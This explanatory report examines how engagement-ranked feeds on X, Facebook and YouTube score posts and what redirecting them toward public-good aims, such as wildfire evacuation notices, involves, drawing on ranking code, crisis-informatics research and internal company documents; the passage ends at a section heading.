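# Redirecting engagement-optimized recommender systems toward public-good objectives

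## How an engagement-ranked feed works and what redirecting it means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. The feeds of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) are recommender systems that rank mainly toward an engagement objective, which is the goal of maximizing measured actions such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Several of these platforms began with a chronological list and gave it up for a commercial reason, which is that people spend more time on a ranked feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a day-long workshop with people from seven platforms and several universities, cites 2020 experiments in which Meta moved some users to a roughly chronological feed. Over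 the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

The same feeds carry flood warnings, polling dates and vaccine advice, and platforms sometimes try to make their ranking promote these too. An objective switch is a deliberate change in what the ranking should achieve, whether it lasts for three days of a wildfire or permanently. It can raise a false alarm, miss the event, reach the wrong audience or have the opposite of the intended effect. Which of these happens depends a good deal on where in the ranking system the platform makes the change.

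### From 1,700 posts to one screen

X is the best documented case, because the company has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the 2025 version. When someone opens the For You tab, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests find the rest elsewhere on the platform. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

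For each surviving post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, including the probability that this user will like it, reply to it or repost it. (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about the newer code, reports about sixty predictions by August 2026.) The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and then applies further multipliers to the total. With the default settings, a post from a stranger keeps 75% of its score and a reply keeps 75%, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56%. Further filters can remove posts that another model has labelled as spam or violent. Finally, the software inserts advertisements, account suggestions and other modules among the ranked posts, at positions fixed in the code.

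The weighted sum in the middle is the ranking score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgments about what each action is worth.

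X published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed them for the Russian site SecurityLab: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Readers of the code soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to explain why it doesn't.

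These numbers change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release, found that by early December 2026 a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72.

### Three posts and a fire

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and a resident opens the app. Three of the candidates are original posts from accounts the resident follows: an argument about the mayor, a photo of a dog, and an evacuation notice from the county fire service. The weights below are X's from August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the other predictions and the later adjustments.

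| Post | Like (0.5) | Repost (1) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | "Not interested" (−43.2) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.412 |
| Dog photo | 0.24 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.268 |
| Evacuation notice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.067 |

The notice scores 0.010 + 0.020 + 0.020 + 0.060 − 0.043 = 0.067. It comes last by a wide margin, even though people are more likely to copy and send its link than those of the other two posts. The argument ranks first because of replies, which contribute 0.400 of its 0.412 points. The system is working correctly, since people do argue about mayors and few reply to an evacuation notice.

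The notice's probabilities are also low because the model has very few examples to learn from. It learns from logs of what people saw and what they then did. Say one logged view in a million is of an evacuation notice, and 0.4% of the people who see one reply. A billion logged views would then contain a thousand views of such notices and four replies, scattered across fires, floods, languages and countries. So the model has to rely on similar posts, perhaps the fire service's posts about hydrant testing, which also get few replies. The low score then keeps the notice off people's screens, so the logs gain few new examples. The app also doesn't record whether people leave the house, which is the action that matters most.

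X gives very large weights to actions that users rarely take, but this helps less with rare events, such as evacuations. A larger weight on copying links, for example, raises every post whose link people are likely to copy. A platform can set separate weights for one kind of post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X gives a predicted reply a weight of 20 instead of 5 on original posts from accounts that follow the user and that the user follows back. But the software must first recognize the kind of post, and the model would still have had few examples from which to learn the probabilities that those weights multiply. X does show new posts from smaller accounts to strangers as a trial, but according to Mick it does so around position 16, which is reasonable for an unknown comedian's post but too far down the feed for an evacuation order.

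### Four places to put a different aim

The easiest change is to adjust the weights. Platforms already vary them by topic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook in 2021 stopped giving political posts credit for predicted comments and shares, and that two other platforms also used modified ranking for civic and health content. In the example, setting the reply weight to zero lowers the argument's rank, but the dog photo then ranks first and the notice second. Also tripling the copied-link weight, from 20 to 60, puts the notice first, by 0.167 to 0.158.

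| Change | Argument | Dog photo | Notice | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.268 | 0.067 | Argument |
| Reply weight 0 | 0.012 | 0.118 | 0.047 | Dog photo |
| Reply weight 0, copied-link weight 60 | 0.092 | 0.158 | 0.167 | Notice |
| Added term of 0.25 for the notice | 0.412 | 0.268 | 0.317 | Argument |
| Added term of 0.35 for the notice | 0.412 | 0.268 | 0.417 | Notice |
| Reserved first slot | 0.412 | 0.268 | 0.067 | Notice |

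The new weights would do the same for a false rumour about the fire if people were also pasting it into their group chats, because the weights apply to users' actions, and bad information can prompt the same actions as good information.

Li and Gao studied this more systematically by simulating X's 2023 ranking on posts about the 2024 US election. They tried 2,083 sets of weights and measured how exposure was divided between posts linking to low- and high-credibility sources. About 74% of the sets shifted exposure toward the low-credibility posts. A gate, which shrinks a post's whole score when the model predicts few replies and quotes, worked better. At a strict setting, it cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8%.

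Although this simulation rates posts by their source rather than by whether their claims are true, it is fairly good evidence that tuning weights is a crude way to pursue quality. But a gate built to hold back misinformation would push the evacuation notice further down, because the notice has the lowest predicted replies of the three posts.

A platform can instead add a term that has nothing to do with engagement:

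S = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ + λv

Here v scores the post for something the platform values, and λ sets how much that score counts. The score might be a rating of the source's reliability, a prediction of how users would answer a survey about the post, or a classifier's estimate of whether people on opposing political sides would both approve of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such terms were widely used and that five of the seven platforms were already working with surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Predictions of survey answers are rough, and one platform put their typical correlation with people's real answers at around 0.2.

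Suppose the notice has v = 1 and the other two posts have v = 0. The notice reaches the top once λ exceeds 0.412 − 0.067 = 0.345, which is more than five times its engagement score. A λ of 0.1 would leave it in last place. In general, λ has to exceed the gap in engagement scores divided by the gap in value scores, so a less certain classifier, which narrows the value gap, requires a larger λ. If the classifier gave the notice 0.9 and the argument 0.2, λ would have to exceed 0.49. For someone who does not follow the fire service, X's 0.75 multiplier cuts the notice's engagement score to 0.050 before the value term is added, so λ would have to be larger still.

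A real feed has 1,700 candidates, and the notice must outscore all of them. If one post scores 1.5, λ must exceed 1.43. The λ term then outweighs everything else in the score, and if v measures the source, the fire service's recruitment advert would also go to the top.

At that point it may be more honest to use a hard constraint, a rule that applies whatever the score. For example, the platform could reserve the first slot for an official notice, moving the argument and the dog photo down one. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code already does this for more routine purposes, placing suggested accounts to follow at position 6 and any survey at position 12. Constraints can also remove posts. The same code includes a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations for Brazil's 2026 elections.

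A reserved slot avoids disputes over the value of λ but leaves the harder question of who decides which post deserves the slot and which users should see it. The slot also reaches only people who open the feed, and perhaps not immediately. X can reuse a stored pool of scored posts for three minutes, so a notice that depends on that pool could miss someone who refreshes during that time.

The remaining option is to leave the ranking alone and add an alert module that shows a banner or sends a phone notification outside the ranked feed. A notification can also reach someone who has not opened the app.

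### What it means to say a feed was steered

All of these changes alter what people see, but that alone does not show that they have larger effects. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same ten posts in different orders, and asked which ones they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%, but made no significant difference to whether people found it relevant, trustworthy or well made.

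Beliefs and behaviour are harder to change, or at least the changes are harder to detect. A platform can count how many residents saw an evacuation notice, for example, without knowing how many left. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They caution that this does not prove platforms have no effect, because experiments on individual users miss effects on publishers and on society at large. A newer study of nearly 5,000 X users by Gauthier and colleagues, summarized by Nature Asia (2026), does suggest that turning on the For You feed may move political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persists after users return to a chronological feed.

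A deeper way to redirect a feed is to change its learned objective, meaning what the prediction model has learned to predict. New weights, an added term or a reserved slot leave the model still forecasting clicks and replies. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) includes an expert comment that nobody at X needs to write a political slant into the code if a model trained on past attention has already learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That is an interpretation, not a measurement, but it describes how predictions can contain a preference that doesn't appear in any published weight. To change that preference, the platform has to train the model to predict something else, or train it on different user behaviour for long enough.

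The organization around the model has objectives too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in the ranking formula from the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a change launches, the goals that teams pursue over six to twelve months, and company-wide targets such as daily users. Changing the objective in the formula can leave the others unchanged, and they can then work against the new objective. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Had the company relied on a two-week launch test, it might well have rejected the quality terms based on that kind of early gain.

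## What people need from a feed in an emergency and what engagement ranking gives them

A platform that wants its feed to help in an emergency has to know what people would find helpful. Researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people, organizations and technology produce and use information in emergencies, have worked on this question for about twenty years. A central idea of the field, according to Leysia Palen and Kenneth Anderson's *Crisis Informatics* (2016), is that people use their own phones and computers, often inventively, to cope with uncertainty.

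Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on disasters in *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* and found less panic than films tend to show. People make quick decisions with whatever information they have, and neighbours usually begin the rescue work. People also rarely rely on official messages alone. *At the X-roads* (Arney, 2023), an article based on an interview with Palen, describes them combining official bulletins with word from neighbours, friends and family. Someone who receives an evacuation order may well go online to check whether the fire is really close and whether the rest of the street is leaving.

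People also go online to find help. During Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, residents posted requests for rescue. These posts showed where people needed help, according to *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated disaster posts.

Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2016) treat rumours as a regular feature of crises, because people are trying together to explain events with very little information. A rumour can be true, and *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) argues that rumours are especially valuable when official sources have a reason to hide something. But people can also fit true facts into a wrong story. Someone might take a real photograph of a dry fire hydrant as proof of a plot, for instance. In a University of Washington article (2026), Starbird calls this being misled by "faulty frames".

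These findings suggest six things that a useful emergency feed would provide.

| Need | What it means during a wildfire |
|---|---|
| Recency | The latest order appears above the ones it replaces |
| Location | The post is about the reader's own street or evacuation zone |
| Authority | The reader can tell who wrote the post and how they know |
| Actionability | The reader learns which road to take or which shelter is open |
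| Correction | People who saw a false or outdated post find out |
| Reach | The post gets to people who don't follow its source |

### Nine hours in Altadena

On January 7, 2025, two large fires started near Los Angeles. The Palisades fire began at about 10:30 in the morning, and the Eaton fire began in Altadena at 6:18 in the evening. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data (2026)* counts 17 deaths in the Eaton fire, all of them west of Lake Avenue. Fifteen were in an area that received its first evacuation order at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the fire started. (An outside review, Fortune (2025) reported, blamed delayed warnings on outdated alert policies and a lack of resources.)

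Officials issued no evacuation order for that area during those nine hours, so no feed could have promoted one, even with a slot reserved for official notices. But a neighbour's video of flames on a named street might have helped, so a feed that favours official sources also needs a way to promote good unofficial reports.

Engagement ranking can fail to give people the practical information they need in an emergency. The Verge's *Social media platforms are not built for this* describes a journalist's TikTok feed filling overnight with burning houses on streets the journalist didn't recognize. TikTok had no option to show the newest posts first, and the journalist's questions about shelters, masks and whether to leave went unanswered. Instagram seemed slightly better, mainly for people who already followed someone posting useful links. This is one person's experience, but the lack of a newest-first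 option applied to all TikTok users.

When a feed ranks by popularity, an order issued at 3:25 a.m. has to compete with posts that have been collecting reactions all evening. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality (2026)* describes a simulation with two rules, one showing the newest message first and the other showing the most reshared, and predicts that the reshare rule will reinforce itself, with early favourites crowding out newer messages whatever their quality. Feeds that predict each user's reactions are more sophisticated, so the effect may be weaker in practice. X's 48-hour age limit helps little, because a post about a fire can be out of date long before then.

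A newest-first feed can also bury a useful notice under hundreds of newer posts. People need the newest posts about their own area, but software often can't tell which place a post is about. Neighbours would understand "It's at the end of our road", for example, but the phrase is almost useless to a classifier. For *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe and interviewed 11, and found that working out exact locations from posts was still an obstacle.

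### Who gets the attention

The largest recent study of wildfire posts gives some idea of which sources people hear from. In *Politicized Attention Shifts Amplify Polarization in the Information Ecosystem during California Wildfires*, Chen, Hagen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,349,990 X posts written in California between January 2016 and February 2025. A language model identified the agencies, officials, charities and news organizations mentioned in each post and labelled the attitude toward each as positive, negative or neutral.

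The researchers then took reposts from 2020 onward that mentioned government and calculated the negative share in three ways. Counting each user equally measures what people express. Weighting by views measures what they see, and weighting by likes, reposts and replies measures what they react to. At the peak during the Los Angeles fires, the negative share was 39.2% by user, 49.8% by views and 80.2% by reactions.

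People reacted overwhelmingly to criticism, and a model trained on those reactions could learn to show more of it. But the figures don't show that the feed was promoting anger. The negative share of views was only about 11 points above the share among users, and even that gap might come from critics having more followers, because Chen and colleagues could not observe the ranking itself. Negative posts were also not necessarily false. Altadena's residents had good reason to criticize a warning that came nine hours late.

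The study also found a more worrying change in which accounts were at the centre of the conversation. For each year, the researchers mapped replies and reposts among the 2,000 most connected accounts. In the earlier years, the hubs included weather and fire-response accounts alongside mainstream news. After 2023, they were increasingly politicians and partisan influencers. The accounts also split into more separate clusters. The share with a link outside their own cluster fell from about 75% in 2022 to about 59% in 2024, which leaves an evacuation notice fewer routes from one group to another.

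The most reposted messages changed too. During California's lightning fires of 2020, an eyewitness account was reposted most, 10,964 times. In January 2025, the top two posts were both by Bill Essayli, a California politician, and had 13,739 and 12,100 reposts. Local news and scanner accounts got around 4,000 to 5,000 reposts.

*Extreme Weather* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that 44 false or misleading posts by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones about the Los Angeles fires had 408 million views on X. Relevant posts from ten major news outlets had 148 million views, and those from ten emergency organizations had 33 million.

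These totals don't show what people near the fires saw, because they include viewers everywhere. The comparison also depends on the deliberate choice of one extremely popular account. Engagement may not explain all of Jones's advantage, since X sells "prioritized ranking" to paying subscribers. Still, the emergency organizations got less than a tenth as many views as one conspiracy theorist, which seems like a poor result for a feed people turn to in a fire.

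### False posts, old posts and useful posts

The same report examines 300 false or misleading posts about extreme weather, 100 each from X, YouTube and Meta's platforms. Researchers started with the accounts of prominent climate deniers, ranked matching posts by likes and used an AI tool to help find the misleading ones. Two researchers had to agree on each post. In the sample, 38% of posts are about the Los Angeles fires, 14% about Hurricane Helene and 5% about Hurricane Milton.

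This is a sample of the most-liked false posts from a chosen list of accounts, so it can't show what share of disaster posts were false or whether false posts generally did better than true ones. The finding that 88% of the X posts came from verified accounts is similarly limited, because the report has no comparable figure for accurate posts.

The sample is better evidence of how platforms handled popular falsehoods. Only three of the 300 posts carried a fact-check or a Community Note, which is a correction written by users. X shows a note only if enough contributors with different points of view approve it, which may be slow when a fire has already become a political argument. On YouTube, the researchers opened the 100 videos without logging in and checked the top five recommendations beside each. For 30 of them, at least one recommendation was another misleading video about weather or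 climate.

People also corrected some false claims themselves. After AI-generated images of a burning Hollywood sign spread online, one evacuee posted a TikTok video from a San Diego hotel saying that the sign had not been on fire (Los Angeles Times, 2025). But TikTok ranked her video like any other, so there was no guarantee that it would reach the people who had seen the fake images.

Fact-checks are also the wrong tool for a post that was true when someone wrote it. If a road that was open at six closes by eight, the post saying it is open needs to be removed or updated, and people who already read it need to be told. Ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes and replies does neither. Some false stories last much longer than the emergency. A year after the fires, a survivor told Michigan Public (2026) that social media could still turn "one kernel of truth" into rage bait.

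The 2024 hurricanes show that engagement has little to do with whether advice is good. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a post by Jones claiming that FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, was confiscating food after Helene. It had more than 431,000 views and no Community Note. The group also reports that false posts after Helene and Milton made some victims reluctant to apply for aid. People who left before Milton had much less to film, and The Verge recalls that some of the most visible posts came from influencers who stayed behind to film the storm.

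In July 2025, floods in Texas killed at least 130 people. A week later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted 8.4 million views on 30 misleading posts, none of which carried a label or note. Some blamed cloud seeding or "weather weapons". A cloud-seeding company received more than 100 death threats. The group also links such stories to attacks on weather radar, which forecasters use to warn people about storms. In one attack, a man disabled a radar in Oklahoma City. The group doesn't trace that attack to any particular post, and view counts from after the flood don't measure whether Texans saw warnings before it. But if such stories do encourage attacks on radar, they can weaken future warnings before those warnings reach a feed.

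### Where engagement helps

Engagement ranking is best at meeting the need for reach. The journalist Dexter Thomas followed an Instagram account that usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views for AI videos of motorcycles. When the Los Angeles fires started, it posted a fake video of the Hollywood sign burning and got a million views. Its next video, of firefighters rescuing baby animals, got 23 million. In *TikTok’s algorithm appears to be boosting LA wildfire misinformation*, a piece for the watchdog group Media Matters, Little (2025) similarly found false fire videos with far more views than their accounts had followers.

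These examples are depressing, but they show that a feed can quickly reach millions of people who have never heard of the source, which an emergency service would love to do. The Verge's writer got a feed full of fire content overnight without asking for it. In 2020, reposting carried an eyewitness account further than any politician's message.

There is also evidence that attention helps responders. Purohit and colleagues describe how research teams have used posts to map damage and improve flood forecasts. Local emergency managers in their survey rated social media very highly for understanding what was happening. Earlier work by University of Waterloo researchers found that monitoring posts can help firefighters identify and react to emergencies faster, according to the university's *The wildfire paradox*.

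In the team's newer study, which the university announced in April 2026, Garros Gong and colleagues matched California wildfires from 2007 to 2021 with tweets that named them. They scored each fire's visibility using the number of tweets, the population of the nearest metropolitan area and the distance to it. Fires with higher scores had more personnel. Among fires that already had many personnel, those with higher scores also cost more per acre. Gong suggests that emotional posts with little information can make a fire seem more urgent and distort where crews go.

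This is plausible, but the study cannot establish that posts caused the extra spending. A fire near a city gets a high score partly because of the city, and it may need more crews per acre because there are more homes to protect. The researchers controlled for the fire's size and other factors, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. Adding the combined effect of visibility and personnel to their cost model reduced its average error by only about 0.3%.

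Most of this evidence supports public posting and sharing more than it supports engagement ranking. Much of the early research studied Twitter when its timeline still showed the newest posts first. A person asking for rescue needs a responder to find the post, and a responder might find it as easily with a keyword search as in a ranked feed. The case for ranking is strongest when the person who should see a post doesn't know what to search for or whom to follow.

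Better ranking weights don't help a post that the platform's filters block. Thred's *Facebook algorithm under fire for blocking wildfire posts* describes Facebook's automated systems blocking people's emergency updates during fires in Northern California.

### From Twitter to X

For years, Twitter was the closest thing to a shared emergency feed. It was quick and public. People used it during the San Diego wildfires of 2007, and later routinely used it to ask questions, pass on warnings and organize help. Emergency agencies used it too.

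Twitter's decline started before Elon Musk bought the company. Palen told Arney that until about 2012, people on Twitter showed the same altruism that researchers saw in physical disaster zones, and that others then began using social media to exploit the vulnerable. After Musk's purchase in 2022, the company gave paying accounts more prominence and relied on Community Notes in place of professional fact-checkers, according to Mediaweek's *Elon Musk’s wildfire comments expose social media’s role in crisis communication*. In the same article, the researcher Renée DiResta says that X "used to be the place to go for accurate information in emergencies" but has become far less useful. During the Los Angeles fires, Musk posted that "DEI means people DIE", referring to diversity programmes.

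X also restricted free access to its data. Purohit and colleagues note that this made work harder for researchers and emergency managers, and it also makes the decline harder to measure. The survey by Purohit and colleagues ended in September 2022, just before Musk took over, so its favourable ratings describe the old Twitter. Chen and colleagues found that politicians replaced agencies as hubs, which is consistent with a decline, but a change in who uses X could produce the same pattern.

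No single platform has taken over Twitter's role. The public is now spread across several, so an agency may have to post the same order and watch for replies on each one. Bluesky, a competitor to X, let users pin a feed about the Los Angeles fires, but people had to be on Bluesky and know to pin it. Palen expects people to adapt to the loss of Twitter, though they will have to work harder to get official information. She argues for platforms built specifically for disasters, with carefully chosen features and limits.

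### Watch Duty

Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app, is such a platform. John Mills founded it after struggling to find information when a fire threatened his home in Sonoma County in 2020. Davidson (2025), in *Outpacing Government?*, describes a staff of 15 and more than 150 volunteers, including active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and reporters. They monitor radio scanners, wildfire cameras, social media and other public sources, then write updates for people near a fire. The app also maps fire perimeters, evacuation orders and shelters. It is free, but extra features such as flight tracking cost $25 a year.

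Watch Duty is still a feed, but people choose what goes into it, and location determines who gets it. A post about the wind changing direction doesn't need to attract replies to reach people nearby. The same team follows a fire from start to finish, so it can replace old information as conditions change. Mills (2025) writes in *No one should need the Watch Duty app* that users sometimes learn of danger half an hour before an official warning, which gives them time to pack and find their pets.

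Mills also claims that people in an emergency never tire of information. Many emergency managers disagree and limit their alerts, partly because they fear people will start ignoring them. Someone who has just installed a fire app because of a nearby fire may want every update, but that doesn't show how the rest of the public would respond. Neither Mills nor Davidson gives an error rate for the app's reports or data on whether its users evacuate sooner.

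Watch Duty's authority also depends partly on official agencies. Several county fire agencies work with it, but Cal Fire, the state agency, has warned people not to treat such apps as official sources and, according to Mills, does not give it up-to-date data. Human checking also takes many people. In early 2025 Watch Duty covered only wildfires in 22 western states, whereas a general platform would have to handle floods, earthquakes and shootings in dozens of languages.

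Watch Duty's biggest weakness is reach, which is the main strength of engagement-ranked feeds. Two million people downloaded the app in one week of January 2025, many presumably because they could already see or smell the fire. A writer for 404 Media installed it during dinner, after emergency alerts went off on the family's phones. Mills would keep official alerts off social media until platforms deal with the comments and reposts that distort them. That would protect the alerts but lose a chance to reach people on TikTok who have never heard of Watch Duty.

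## Lasting changes of objective at Facebook and YouTube

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) to encourage comments and reposts, which Mills blames for distorting official alerts. The company presented this change of objective as good for users and set no end date for it. YouTube has changed its objective several times since 2012. Both companies had to turn a worthy aim into something software could count, and much of what followed depended on the measures they chose.

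### Thirty points for a comment

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to people, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an article based on internal company documents, describes a second, less publicized motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reports that the company came up with the plan quickly in December 2017.

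To measure how meaningful an interaction was, Facebook gave it points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook judged the change by these points and ranked the News Feed to maximize them.

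A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" was an early beneficiary. It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before the multipliers. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook in autumn 2018 to say that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, because its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

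In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80%, and that the team blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks but admitted that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

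These accounts need some caution, because an algorithm is a convenient excuse for a nasty campaign. But the incentive was real. Suppose a cheerful post gets 100 likes and two long comments, which is worth 160 points, and an attack gets 50 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten long comments, which is worth 450. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the multipliers.) Ten posts split evenly between the two kinds earn 3,050 points. If eight of the ten are attacks, they earn 3,920, or 29% more.

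The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests that August. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The change seems to have done more to ease the company's private worry about engagement than to achieve its public aim.

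Staff proposed repairs to MSI, including a reduction in "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Reducing that term for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked to extend it. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the metric it was meant to repair.

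### The angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to reconstruct how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. Facebook introduced five reactions in 2016 and from 2017 counted each as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like and shows stronger feeling. An employee warned early on that this might favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait.

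| Date | Value of "angry", in likes | Value of "love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Anger was the rarest reaction. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added up to only about 3% of the points from likes. But in 2019, data scientists found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. The reaction was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it when they disliked something, which would have shown them more posts like it.

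In July 2019, Facebook staff began circulating a proposal to reduce the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because it did not want to treat some emotions as better than others. In 2020, more than a year after the proposal, it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after more research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Afterward, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

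Giving anger zero weight was also only a partial fix. In the invented example, it cuts the attack's score from 450 points to 350, still more than twice the cheerful post's 160, because most of the attack's points come from comments. Until the same round of changes, even a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push things up the feed.

Demotions did not reliably compensate for these boosts. When Facebook's software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which was high enough to rank first even after being halved.

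Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", in the words of its spokesman Andy Stone, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This is true, but the internal researchers had claimed only that the ranking rewarded anger and that publishers and parties were responding. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, came closer to answering them. He said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. That is a reasonable but incomplete answer, because the company had turned down some of that team's proposals.

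Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, objected that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. In the first half of 2018, traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell 46%, while traffic to ABC News fell 12%. These figures help explain why a company might hesitate to change how it ranks political content again, though they don't establish bias, since sites differed in how much they relied on Facebook.

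### YouTube: from views to watch time to stars

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos with many views. According to a magazine feature that VideoNuze republished, this encouraged creators to use misleading tricks such as racy thumbnails, because a click counted even if the viewer left immediately. Cristos Goodrow, who took over search and recommendations in 2011, gives an example in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one video after another but finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, yet every click looks like a success.

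In 2012 YouTube added watch time, how long people stay with a video, to its recommender's objective. Views immediately fell 20%. The company kept the change, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it brought more people back to the site in the long run.

Watch time can be high even when viewers spend that time poorly. Goodrow gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model trained on these answers predicts ratings for everyone else. YouTube keeps some of the answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions against them.

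A four-star threshold may be easy to meet, since several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organized said that people rarely pick anything below four on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey worked around this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

Viewers may also give five stars to a video that is wrong, such as one claiming to prove that the Earth is flat, and a better measure of satisfaction won't fix that. For news, science and health, YouTube added judgments that don't come from viewers. Since 2017 it has given priority to authoritative sources when people search for news, and in January 2019 it announced that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules.

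YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, explains how the site identifies borderline and authoritative videos. Up to nine outside evaluators assess each video they review, following public guidelines, and doctors advise on medical claims. Models trained on the evaluators' consensus then score the rest of the site. YouTube ranks borderline videos lower in recommendations and highly authoritative ones higher on news and information topics. On average, 93% of the top ten results for "Brexit" came from high-authority channels. Because verified videos take time to make, YouTube also began to show short previews of written articles in search results for breaking news.

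YouTube reported that watch time of borderline content from recommendations fell 70% in the United States between January and early autumn 2019, after more than 30 changes. This figure counts only recommendations from channels the viewer does not subscribe to, so it leaves out viewing by people who subscribe to a conspiracy channel or follow a link from elsewhere. YouTube says that most views of borderline content now come from outside such recommendations.

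### Checking the 70%

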